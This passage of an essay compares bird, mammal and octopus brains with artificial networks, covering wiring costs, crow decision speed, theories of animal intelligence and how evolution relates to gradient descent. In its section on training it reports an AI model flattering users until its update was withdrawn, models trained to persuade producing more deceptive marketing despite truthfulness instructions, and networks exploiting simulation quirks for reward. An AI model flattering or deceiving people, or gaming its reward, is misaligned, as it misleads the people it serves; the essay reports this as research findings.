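Signals also take time to travel. In the human brain, a signal needs from a few milliseconds to more than 15 to cross between the two halves, depending on the fibre. Thicker fibres are faster but take up more room. Signal speed is proportional to the diameter of an insulated fibre, but only to the square root of the diameter of a bare one. If a brain becomes twice as wide and its signals must cross it in the same time, an insulated fibre has to be twice as thick as well as twice as long, so it takes up 8 times the volume. A bare fibre has to be four times as thick and takes up 32 times the volume. It usually takes fewer resources to do most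 of the processing locally and send only the results over a distance.

Birds seem to have evolved the same arrangement. Güntürkün and colleagues report that the wiring of the pigeon's pallium is a small-world network of specialised modules with a core of well-connected hubs, much like that of mammals. But they caution against treating this as a sign of intelligence, since many species have such wiring whether or not they are clever. It seems to result from the need to send signals efficiently, and may have little to do with planning or tool use.

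### Two fast crows

Chappell suggested in 2016 that a small brain with short connections might also be fast. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a relevant experiment by Philipp Schmidbauer and Andreas Nieder of the University of Tübingen. The Transmitter's *Crows have brains ‘in the fast lane’* (2026) reported that the crows made accurate perceptual decisions twice as fast as primates.

The task is standard in research on humans and monkeys. A crow watches a cloud of moving dots on a touchscreen, some of which drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random. It pecks a target on the side it thinks they are drifting towards, and a correct answer earns a mealworm. *Two Crows Took a Classic Psychology Test* (Cockerill, 2026) describes two male carrion crows that each trained for more than 100 sessions before data collection began. They could take their time over each answer,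 but on average they took 235 milliseconds, about half as long as humans or monkeys in earlier studies.

When only 3 per cent of the dots moved together, the crows were right 56 to 57 per cent of the time, according to Daily Baltic's *Carrion crows make decisions twice as fast as primates* (2026). With clear motion they were right almost every time.

Schmidbauer and Nieder also recorded from 248 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, the crow's counterpart of the prefrontal cortex. The neurons began to distinguish left from right about 70 milliseconds after the dots started moving. Their activity then built up until it reached a threshold and the crow responded, according to the university's announcement on idw, *Krähen entscheiden doppelt so schnell wie Menschen und Affen* (2026). Schmidbauer's conference abstract, *Neurons in the Crow NCL Accumulate Evidence During Rapid Decision-Making*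 (2026), also reports that activity rose with the strength of the motion and predicted the crow's choice even when the choice was wrong or the dots were moving entirely at random.

This is what neuroscientists see in primates, and a model called evidence accumulation describes it. A running total starts at zero. Each moment of motion pushes it up for "right" or down for "left", with some noise, and the animal responds when the total reaches an upper or lower threshold. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

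P = 1 / (1 + e^(−kC))

where C is the share of dots moving together and k grows with the height of the threshold and shrinks with the noise. The crows' result at 3 per cent gives a k of about 8.7. The formula then predicts 93 per cent correct when 30 per cent of the dots move together, and over 99 per cent at 60, which fits the near-perfect scores on clear motion. Lowering the threshold makes decisions faster but less accurate. Halving it would cut the 93 per cent to 79.

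We can't tell from this experiment whether crows are faster than primates because their brains are smaller. The difference is about 235 milliseconds, and a signal that takes 15 milliseconds to cross the human brain would have to cross it about 16 times to account for that, so shorter connections are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nieder points to natural selection for speed in birds, which steer by sight in flight and aim their beaks at small things when they forage.

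The comparison also needs care because there were only two crows and the human figures come from past experiments, as Live Science's *Crows may make lightning-fast decisions, sometimes twice as fast as humans* notes. A fair test would give crows, monkeys and people the same display and compare their accuracy as well as their speed.

For the convergence argument, the rising total is more interesting than the speed. Nieder told Live Science that evolution "may have independently developed similar solutions to the same computational problem", but Schmidbauer's abstract calls the principles "conserved", which biologists normally use for something inherited from a common ancestor. Both can't be right about the same mechanism, and recordings from crows and monkeys alone don't show which is. If the common ancestor of birds and mammals already made simple choices this way, the two groups are a single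 example of the mechanism evolving rather than two independent ones.

### Training networks with a wiring cost

The units of an ordinary artificial network have no positions, so a connection between any two of them costs the same. Researchers can change this by giving each unit a place in an imaginary space and adding a wiring charge to the error that training reduces:

total error = task error + λ × (|w₁|d₁ + |w₂|d₂ + … + |wₙ|dₙ)

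Here w is the weight of a connection, d is its length and λ sets how heavily wiring is penalized. Suppose λ is 0.01 and two connections both have a weight of 0.5, but one has length 1 and the other length 10. The short one adds 0.005 to the total error and the long one adds 0.05. If removing either would raise the task error by 0.02, only the short one is worth keeping.

In 2023, Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, to make simple inferences. They gave each unit a position in three-dimensional space and penalized long connections during training. The trained networks had small-world wiring with distinct modules. Units with similar functions ended up close together, and many single units responded to combinations of several things, as neurons in the primate cortex do.

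The networks had no animal ancestry, so inheritance can't explain the resemblance. Training them on a task while penalizing wiring was enough to produce it. Small networks with simple tasks develop these features too, which counts against treating the features as signs of a particular way of thinking. The result also suggests that penalizing wiring could make a network somewhat more brainlike.

### What limits a large model

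Communication is also the main physical limit on large models. Adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, which cites these figures from a review by Dally and colleagues, proposes giving artificial units active dendrites so that they need to send less to one another.

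If a language model has 100 billion weights and its chips must fetch all of them for each piece of a word it produces, the fetching takes 65 joules per piece, at 0.65 nanojoules per weight. Doing 100 billion additions takes 0.002 joules. A human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, would use 65 joules in a little over three seconds. Companies reduce the energy used by using shorter numbers and by answering many users at once with the same fetch. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, which would run a brain for about 43 seconds.

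A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so its chips must also exchange results over links that are slower than their own memory. Engineers keep the heaviest traffic local, much as the crow's brain does. Many recent models also leave most of their weights idle at any moment. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has a trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them, or 3.2 per cent, for each piece of text. This is close to Levy and Baxter's 3 per cent only by coincidence, because their figure is a share of neurons rather than weights. In both cases, though, the saving comes from using only part of the network at a time.

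Werbos and Wack conclude from such parallels that AI faces the same resource limits as the brain, though through different mechanisms. Their paper is often speculative, but engineering evidence supports this conclusion.

There are two important differences, however. The first is that a company can buy a bigger energy supply, which a bird can't do. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5 per cent of the world's total, and expected this to more than double by 2030. Not all of that is for AI, but it shows that the energy limit depends mostly on money and can rise a lot in a few years.

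The other difference is whether the optimization process accounts for energy use. Natural selection acts on an animal's thinking and its energy needs together, so an extra spike counts against the animal even if it serves a useful purpose. Pretraining normally measures only how well the model predicts text. Engineers consider the cost of running the model when they choose its size and layout beforehand, but gradient descent gets no signal about which solutions use less energy. Physical limits therefore affect a large model's size and layout more than what it learns.

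### Likeness with and without the limits

These limits weaken the claim that artificial networks are like animal brains. Crows and apes evolved separately, but both had to use energy for spikes, carry the weight of their brains and wait for signals to arrive. If these constraints produced a shared feature, the fact that it evolved more than once is no reason to expect it in a network without them. Small-world wiring and attention are good candidates for such a feature. On Lennie's account, attention is necessary because the brain's energy supply is fixed.

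Those who think brains and networks are alike can reply that animals can meet the same limits in different ways. Birds have small neurons that use little energy. Human neurons are large, but they have fewer ion channels than the pattern in nine other mammals predicts for their size, which Werbos and Wack interpret as another way to save energy. If animals can save energy in such different ways and still think alike, the pressure to save it can't fully explain the likeness. The problems they solve must explain some of it, and networks face many of the same problems.

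Evidence accumulation shows how hard it can be to separate the two. Some of the noise in the dot task is in the display, where most of the dots move at random. Any system that sees the dots one moment after another does better if it adds up the motion, so a network with a camera might well develop a running total like a crow's. But some of the noise is in the crow's neurons, and a digital chip doesn't have that noise. A network that received the whole clip at once could add up the motion in a single pass, without a running total that rises towards a threshold.

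The comparison gives some support to the claim of ease, because engineers can use far more energy and weight than a crow can. But cognition also depends on how neurons are arranged. The raven's pallium may run on a tenth of a watt, and an engineer with far more electricity would still have to work out how to arrange 1.2 billion neurons to make planning for the next day possible.

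## What made magpies, primates and hyenas clever, and what training rewards

A large brain uses so much energy that natural selection should favour it only if it solves problems that matter enough to survival or reproduction. Biologists disagree about which problems those were, and this matters for AI because the inference from animals to networks assumes that both face similar tasks. If every clever lineage became clever by outwitting members of its own species, a network that trains alone might lack a pressure that all of them faced.

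### Company, food and changing conditions

According to the social intelligence hypothesis, animals became clever because they lived in groups, where they had to keep track of relationships, choose good partners and compete with rivals who were also getting cleverer. *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (Ashton, Thornton and Ridley, 2018) credits the idea mainly to the psychologist Nick Humphrey.

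Ecological hypotheses attribute primates' large brains mainly to the demands of finding food. Leaves are everywhere in a tropical forest, but ripe fruit is scattered and soon gone. In Katharine Milton's comparison, cited in Smithsonian Magazine's *What really made primate brains so big*, the fruit-eating spider monkey has to search an area more than 25 times as large as the leaf-eating howler monkey does, and its brain is more than twice the size.

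The cognitive buffer hypothesis is that a large brain helps an animal change its behaviour when the climate or the food supply changes. American Scientist's *Bird Brain Evolution* (2021) gives the example of island birds, which can't easily leave when a hurricane comes and tend to evolve larger brains than their mainland relatives.

| What favoured cleverness | Who should be cleverest | Animals that fit | Animals that don't |
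|---|---|---|---|
| Social life | Animals with many or complicated relationships | Baboons, spotted hyenas | Octopuses, bears |
| Food | Animals whose food is hard to find or extract | Spider monkeys, octopuses | Pheasants, in which birds with poor self-control had broader diets |
| Changing conditions | Animals in variable places | Island birds | Small-brained birds in variable places |

The small-brained birds in the last row are part of a wider pattern. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* reports that birds in variable habitats tend to have either large brains or small ones. A hard winter may favour intelligence or some other way of surviving.

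### Magpies and hyenas

Most tests of these ideas compare species, but Ashton and colleagues compared individual wild Australian magpies, which despite their name don't belong to the crow family. The birds lived in 14 groups of 3 to 12 members. Each bird had to reach around a barrier for food, learn which colour of lid meant food, relearn this when the colours swapped, and remember where on a board the food was. Birds that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and birds from larger groups did better overall. Body size, food intake and fear of new things didn't explain the difference.

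Young magpies took the tests 100, 200 and 300 days after leaving the nest, and the advantage of living in a large group appeared only as they got older. Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, points out that this is evidence that group life trains a bird to be clever, which is different from selecting clever birds over generations. The magpies' development is therefore more like training a network than like evolution. But females that scored higher also bred more successfully, so selection could favour any heritable part of the ability.

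Smulders also asks whether the tests measured motivation, since a keener bird might do better at everything. Ashton and colleagues had checked how long each bird spent on the tasks, which partly addresses this. Later work links cognitive performance to particular kinds of contact. In *Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings*, the best predictors were how many birds' calls a fledgling responded to and how many birds were aggressive towards it. Both predicted performance better than group size did. Encounters with outsiders did not predict it, according to *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine*.

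Spotted hyenas are the best case for the social hypothesis outside the primates. They live in clans of up to about 90, with inherited ranks and alliances, much as baboons do, although the two lineages split 90 to 100 million years ago. Space Daily's *Spotted hyenas evolved unusually large frontal brain regions and social skills* (2026) describes skull scans that Sharleen Sakai and colleagues made of all four living hyena species. The spotted hyena had the largest brain for its body size, and the front of its brain, which is mostly frontal cortex, made up a larger share of the whole than in the other three. But four related species are very few data points, and skull scans measure only the size of a brain region.

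Behavioural evidence gives some support too. In *Group size and social rank predict inhibitory control in spotted hyaenas*, Johnson-Ulrich and Holekamp gave hyenas a self-control test that ravens and chimpanzees had also taken, which uses a transparent cylinder. According to the summary in *Heterogeneity of performances in several inhibitory control tasks*, hyenas that grew up in larger groups did better.

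The pattern does not hold across carnivores. Scientific American reports that Sarah Benson-Amram, Kay Holekamp and colleagues gave a puzzle box to 140 zoo animals from 39 species. Animals with larger brains for their body mass opened it more often, but group size made no difference, and bears, which are mostly solitary, did best. However, *Big Cat Coalitions* reports that lions did better than leopards and tigers on a similar puzzle. Social life may explain some differences between close relatives but few between families.

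### Fruit and self-control

*Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* describes how Alex DeCasien began with two conflicting studies. One had found the largest brains in monogamous primates and the other in species where both sexes have several partners, yet both were presented as support for the social hypothesis. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared more than 140 species, where earlier studies had used 43 at most. After allowing for body size and ancestry, it found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and that neither group size nor mating system predicted brain size.

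Brain size is only a stand-in for ability, however. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes how Evan MacLean and colleagues tested ability directly in 567 animals from 36 species. They used the transparent cylinder and a second task, in which food was always in one place until the animal watched it being moved to another. An animal that still searched the old place had failed to suppress a habit. Total brain volume predicted success best, while group size predicted it poorly. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* reports that species with more varied diets also did better, especially among primates.

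Great tits are an exception to the result on brain volume. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin, 2018) reports that they passed the cylinder test 80 per cent of the time, nearly as often as crows and apes, although a great tit's brain has only 3 per cent of the volume of a raven's. Great tits may have remarkable self-control, but they aren't known for planning, so it seems more likely that the test doesn't measure much of what makes a raven clever.

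### The solitary octopus

Octopuses are the hardest case for the social hypothesis. They mostly live alone, provide little or no parental care, often die after breeding once and sometimes eat one another, so their cleverness didn't come from managing relationships in a stable group.

*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) uses brain measurements from 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Species living on or near the sea floor, where food is generally richer and more varied, had larger brains than open-water species. The effect of habitat was about two-thirds as strong as that of body size. If anything, sociable species had slightly smaller brains (estimated effect −0.26, plausible range −0.60 to 0.17). The result was similar among squid and cuttlefish alone, so it wasn't simply due to large-brained, solitary octopuses.

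The study tested a prediction from a formal model, which assumes that large brains use more energy, that they hold more knowledge, and that knowledge helps an animal survive and breed. An animal can get its knowledge from others or by trial and error, so one route to a large brain requires no company. A toy version shows why rich habitats matter. Suppose a brain of size b brings in r√b calories through what it learns, and burns cb. The best size is then

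b = (r / 2c)²

so if r doubles because the habitat is richer, the best brain is four times as large. Other members of the species don't appear in the formula.

Basava and colleagues measured brains rather than problem solving, and they don't claim to have shown that rich habitats caused large brains. The social hypothesis could also still be right in a broader form. Octopuses have had to compete with fish, hunt them and hide from them, so they faced opponents that changed their behaviour in response, even though they didn't live with them.

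### Why the studies disagree

Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, ran the same analysis on two large sets of primate data. In one, species with larger brains had larger home ranges and were more often active by day. In the other, only home range was clearly related to brain size. When they restricted both sets to the same species and the same brain measurements, diet was significant in one and home range in the other. Group size rarely helped predict brain size, except when they used only the species in a smaller collection from 1981.

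Bird studies have the same problem. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, found that published brain sizes for one parakeet varied so much that those of 159 other species fell within its range. One data set listed a fairywren at 0.98 grams instead of 9.8. They then analysed 59 species of crows and their relatives. Using one measure of environmental variation, they could have concluded that large brains go with staying in one place but not with a variable environment, and using another, which covered only 46 species, they could have concluded the reverse. The estimated effects changed less than the conclusions did, because small shifts were enough to change whether a result was statistically significant.

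Whether brain size correlates with social life or diet also depends partly on how brain size is measured. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found that social life tended to correlate with total brain volume and neocortex size, while diet tended to correlate with brain size relative to body size.

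Robin Dunbar, who proposed the social brain hypothesis, thinks many of these studies are framed wrongly. In *Four errors and a fallacy*, Dunbar and Shultz (2023) argue that diet and group size aren't rival causes. Animals live in groups to solve ecological problems such as predators, managing a group takes a large brain, and a good diet supplies the energy for it. If so, comparing how well diet and group size predict brain size can mislead. Imagine 50 leaf-eating species, 30 of them in large groups, and 50 fruit-eating species, 40 of them in large groups. Large groups favour large brains, but only fruit-eaters get enough energy to support them, so 40 species have large brains. That is 80 per cent of the fruit-eaters but only 57 per cent of the species in large groups. Diet therefore looks like the better explanation, even though social life caused the large brains to evolve.

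This is a fair defence, but the correlation would be the same if searching for fruit favoured large brains and the safety of a group merely gave animals time to grow them.

Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) made a better attempt in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, using a model in which brain size moves gradually towards whatever suits a species' way of life. A species that changed its diet recently may not have caught up. Across 128 primates, leaf-eaters had smaller brains, and species with more complex mating systems had larger ones, while group size had a slight negative effect. Together, these three factors explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. A wider review by Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, combined 584 results from 103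 studies and also supports a social effect, although Basava and colleagues note that nearly all such studies concern mammals and birds.

Social life probably helped to make some lineages clever, then, and octopuses show that it isn't the only route.

### What training rewards

Pretraining does not closely resemble any of these pressures. A language model that predicts the next word of a novel has no rivals, and its predictions don't change the novel. The variety of human writing is a little like a variable environment, but the model doesn't risk hunger when it predicts wrongly.

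Automatic checks are more like hidden food. A model that writes a program gets its reward only if the program passes the tests, and it may have to try many approaches first, as an octopus does when opening a clam. The model doesn't need a partner, and the tests don't become harder in response to what it tries.

The most social part of ordinary training is the attempt to please raters. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network to give each answer a score r so that

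P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer A. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This rewards tact and clear explanation, but also flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the updated model agreed with users too readily. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

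A magpie's companions put a different kind of pressure on it than a rater puts on a network in training. They remember what the magpie did yesterday, compete with it for food, and learn too, while a rater usually judges one exchange and moves on.

### Training models together

Researchers can add the missing rivals to training. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of simple simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, with no human text and no reward except for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. Each side's progress gave the other a new problem, and according to the social hypothesis, the same thing happened among clever animals. However, the agents had built-in actions for grabbing and locking objects, and what they learned was specific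 to that game.

More recently, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues started with language models and trained them on a game based on *Among Us*, in which a crew must work out which member is an impostor (*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They rewarded the models for guessing the impostor from the discussion and for sending messages that helped other models guess correctly. The models learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence, and won about twice as often as models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

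Competition can also produce dishonesty, as the primatologists who wrote about "Machiavellian" intelligence would expect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent, even though they had instructed the models to be truthful. The audiences were language models, so real customers might have been harder to fool.

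In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Because they trained with varied partners, the agents learned to adapt to each new one during play. This made them open to extortion, since a partner could teach them that giving in earned more reward. When two such agents met, each tried to shape the other's behaviour, and they ended up cooperating even though nobody had rewarded cooperation for its own sake.

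These experiments show that social pressure can produce social skills in networks, but not that networks need it to become clever. Developers train models in mathematics and programming largely with automatic checks, and the models' strength in both suggests that networks can become clever without social pressure.

### Do different pressures produce different abilities?

If a mind's abilities depend on what it was selected or trained for, a network should be good at different things from a crow. Some evidence from animals supports the premise. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) tested 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on the social task but not on the nonsocial one. In the crow family, *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* reports that Clark's nutcrackers, which depend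 on stored food, do best on spatial tasks, and the highly social pinyon jays do best on social ones.

The Australian magpies are evidence for the opposite view. None of their four tests was social, so life in a large group seems to have improved their learning in general. Something similar may happen in networks. *SPIRAL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, against itself at a simple three-card form of poker. Its results on mathematics tests improved by 8.6 per cent, although it had practised no mathematics beyond what the game required. But it may already have had much of that ability. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) raised an earlier Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by about 21 points with random rewards, compared with 29 points with rewards for correct answers.

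Human text complicates any prediction about language models, because people have written about feuds, courtship, bargaining, hunting and bad harvests for thousands of years, and a model can learn from it how to solve social and ecological problems that it never faced. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did worse at recognising when someone had unknowingly said something hurtful, apparently because it tended not to commit to an answer.

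However, a system can know about social life without using that knowledge when it takes part. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 play a game in which two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. People often solve this by taking turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even when its partner alternated. It did better when the researchers asked it to predict its partner's next move before choosing, so it could work out what its partner would do but didn't use this unless prompted. This is what one would expect of a system that had read about taking turns but had seldom needed to do it, though GPT-4 dates from 2023 and later models may do better.

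So the reply about text works better for what a model can do than for what it does unprompted, and it is mainly on unprompted behavior that different pressures weaken the claim of likeness. They weaken the claim of ease less, since octopuses became clever without company and language models became strong at mathematics without rivals. But if models learned their social skills from people who had both, those skills are little evidence of what a network could learn without such people. The hide-and-seek agents, which got as far as barricades and ramps, are better evidence on that question.

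## A network compressed into a genome, and how selection differs from gradient descent

A magpie chick inherits its parents' genes, not what they learned about lids and barriers. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) showed with simple arithmetic that genes hold far too little information to describe a finished brain.

The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. There are four kinds, so each holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or at least 10¹⁴ synapses in total. A complete wiring list would have to identify the neuron at the far end of every synapse, which takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, per synapse. The list would therefore need at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold.

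The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a table of all their possible connections would take up a tiny part of what its genome can hold. The wiring is also nearly the same in every worm of an inbred strain. In larger brains the genome can only supply rules for wiring, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. A short rule can still build a large network. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, would wire a grid of any size.

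Animals still inherit a lot of behaviour despite the bottleneck. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' style of burrow. More often, animals inherit a framework that experience fills in. The first time rat pups explore outside the nest, some of their neurons already fire only in particular places, but which places depends on where the pups go.

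Animals therefore improve in two nested loops. Evolution changes the wiring rules over many generations, and within each generation animals change their own synapses as they learn. An animal's synapses are lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to later generations. *The Genomic Code* (2024) points out that a new artificial network starts with random weights, whereas each animal starts with a compressed model that evolution has prepared. But once a network is trained, developers can copy its weights exactly, so every copy starts with everything the original learned in training.

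### A small network that builds a large one

The plans for crow and ape brains both had to fit in a genome, so some of what the brains have in common could result from that compression. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested how such compression affects an artificial network in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. In place of a genome, they used a small network only to produce the weights of a larger one.

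For the simplest task, each unit of the large network had a tag of ten binary digits, loosely modelled on the surface molecules that guide growing nerve fibres to their targets. The small network took the tags of two units and put out the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair built the whole large network. The two networks then improved together:

1. The large network started with random weights and trained briefly on its task.
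2. The small network trained to reproduce the weights that resulted.
3. The small network generated a complete new set of weights. These were only approximate, because it was too small to memorise the originals.
4. The large network resumed training from the new weights, and the cycle began again. For handwritten digits, the researchers ran it 500 times.

They then tested large networks straight from the small one, before any further training. Guessing would score 10 per cent on both tasks.

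| Task | Weights and other numbers in the large network | Compression | Score without further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, the score on digits fell to chance, so the small network had encoded which connection needed which weight, not just the usual range of values.

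A good start matters more to an animal than to a program, because an animal can die while it is still learning. Shuvaev and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which the chance of being alive changes at each step like this:

p(next) = p(now) × [1 − α(1 − c)]

Here c is the share of correct responses and α is how dangerous mistakes are. If α is 0.1, an animal that is right 94 per cent of the time has a 94 per cent chance of surviving ten steps. One that is still guessing is right 10 per cent of the time and has a 39 per cent chance.

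The head start didn't make the networks learn faster afterwards, which surprised the researchers. They had also hoped that compression would keep what was generally useful and discard the rest, so that a small network trained on one task would help with another. In their first test, it didn't help. Weights generated by a small network trained on handwritten digits made a network slightly slower to learn to recognise clothes than random weights did, as if it first had to unlearn the digits.

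The second test, which moved from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers, worked. Copying all the weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10 cut the training time from about 20 passes through the data to one, and weights generated from 92 times fewer numbers did just as well. When only the first layer came from CIFAR-10, the generated version reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. The early layers seem to hold features that many images share, while the last layers hold the details of one task.

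In one experiment, a simulated cheetah earned rewards for moving forwards. Ordinary networks often learned to make it tumble on its head or slide on its back, which scored well. Networks built by the small network made it run normally, and they adapted much faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. The compression was only 4.9-fold, but it seems to have been enough to rule out solutions that depended on quirks of the simulation.

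Real genomes compress far more than any of these networks did. That gap may be less serious than it looks, because a tag needs only one more binary digit each time the number of units doubles, so 37 digits are enough to label every neuron in a human brain. This doesn't show that a small set of rules could wire those neurons to do anything useful. Later work has extended the method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version that specifies a range for each weight and picks a value at random, which is closer to real development. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), networks of linked modules performed as well through a bottleneck as with direct training on both tasks, and their weights were far more compressible.

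The main caveat is that both loops used gradient descent. Shuvaev and colleagues chose it because it is efficient, and they acknowledge that the second step of their cycle is biologically unrealistic. That step writes what the large network has learned back into the "genome", whereas what an animal learns doesn't rewrite the genes it passes on. They argue that the overall effect still resembles Darwinian evolution, because an ability that is worth learning quickly can gradually become innate. The experiment is good evidence that compact rules for building a capable network exist, but it didn't test whether blind selection would find them.

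The genomic bottleneck is a reason for caution about the claim that trained networks resemble brains. Zador notes that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex are wired in much the same way, and suggests that a limited genome favours reusable, general-purpose circuits. If that is why crows and apes both have repeating modules, there is less reason to expect them in a network that is never compressed into a genome.

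But training also involves compression. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of 2 bytes each and trains on 15 trillion tokens of about 4 bytes each. The text is then 300 times as large as the network, so the network can't memorise all of it and has to find regularities. This could also favour general solutions, although it limits what a network can store about its data, not what one network can pass on to the next.

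### Two equations

Evolution and training both work by accumulating small improvements, and writing them down as equations shows how far the resemblance goes. In gradient descent, each weight w changes like this:

new w = w − η × (slope of the error with respect to w)

The slope is how fast the error rises as w increases, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the slope is 2 and η is 0.01, w falls by 0.02.

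For natural selection, Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, gives a standard equation for a trait that a share p of the population has. If individuals with the trait leave 1 + s offspring for every one that the others leave, then in each generation

change in p = s × p × (1 − p) / (1 + s × p)

If half the population has a trait with an advantage of 1 per cent, 50.25 per cent will have it in the next generation. Such a trait takes about 920 generations to spread from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent.

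The two equations look unrelated, but the second can be rearranged. Average fitness in this population is 1 + sp, and the slope of its logarithm with respect to p is s / (1 + sp). So the equation becomes

change in p = p(1 − p) × (slope of the logarithm of average fitness)

This is also a step along a slope, but up towards higher fitness instead of down towards lower error. The size of the step is p(1 − p), which measures how much the population varies. It is largest when half the population has the trait and zero when everyone or no one does. Variation therefore limits how fast a population can evolve, whereas an engineer can choose a network's learning rate.

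*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved a closer connection between selection and gradient descent. In its setup, a program mutates a single network by adding a small random number to each weight at every step, without ever calculating a slope. If the error falls, the program keeps the mutation. If the error rises by ΔU, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection.

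Even so, the network moves down the slope on average. Take one weight for which the slope is 2, mutations of +0.01 or −0.01, and β = 1. A mutation of +0.01 raises the error by 0.02, so the program rejects it about 2 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such mutations it keeps 980, and out of 1,000 mutations of −0.01 it keeps them all. The surplus of 20 moves the weight down by 0.2 over 2,000 attempts, or 0.0001 per attempt. With σ for the typical size of a mutation, the general result is

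average change in w = −(βσ² / 2) × (slope of the error with respect to w)

This is the equation for gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The match is exact only as mutations shrink towards zero, and any single run also varies randomly around the average. If the program keeps only mutations that don't raise the error, the network still moves down the slope, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

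Whitelam and colleagues checked this by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. When the networks had 7,489 adjustable numbers in eight hidden layers, the average of 100 mutating networks was nearly identical to the network trained by gradient descent. With much larger mutations, the two no longer matched, although the mutating networks could still learn to some extent.

Selection moves in the same direction as gradient descent on average, but not at the same speed. In a network with a million weights, a random mutation of typical size σ per weight has a total length of about 1,000σ, since √1,000,000 is 1,000. Under the strict rule, the average progress down the slope is only about 0.4σ, because nearly all of the mutation goes sideways. Gradient descent uses more computation per step to find the slope, but the whole step then goes downhill.

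### What the proof leaves out

The process in the proof is much simpler than evolution by natural selection and differs from it in several ways. Whitelam and colleagues state that more complicated schemes of mutation and selection don't reduce to simple gradient descent.

- **Development.** In the proof, mutations act on the weights directly. In animals they act on genes, and a small change to one wiring rule can alter millions of synapses.
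- **Recombination.** Sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents, so useful mutations that arose in different animals can end up together. The proof concerns one network that never mixes with another.
- **Drift.** Traits can spread or vanish by luck in a finite population. Even a new mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading, because it usually disappears while it is still rare.
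- **Changing environments.** The proof assumes that the same weights always give the same error. An antelope's speed is worth less once the lions get faster.
- **Large jumps.** The citrate-eating bacteria in Lenski's flask needed a duplicated stretch of DNA, which isn't a small change.

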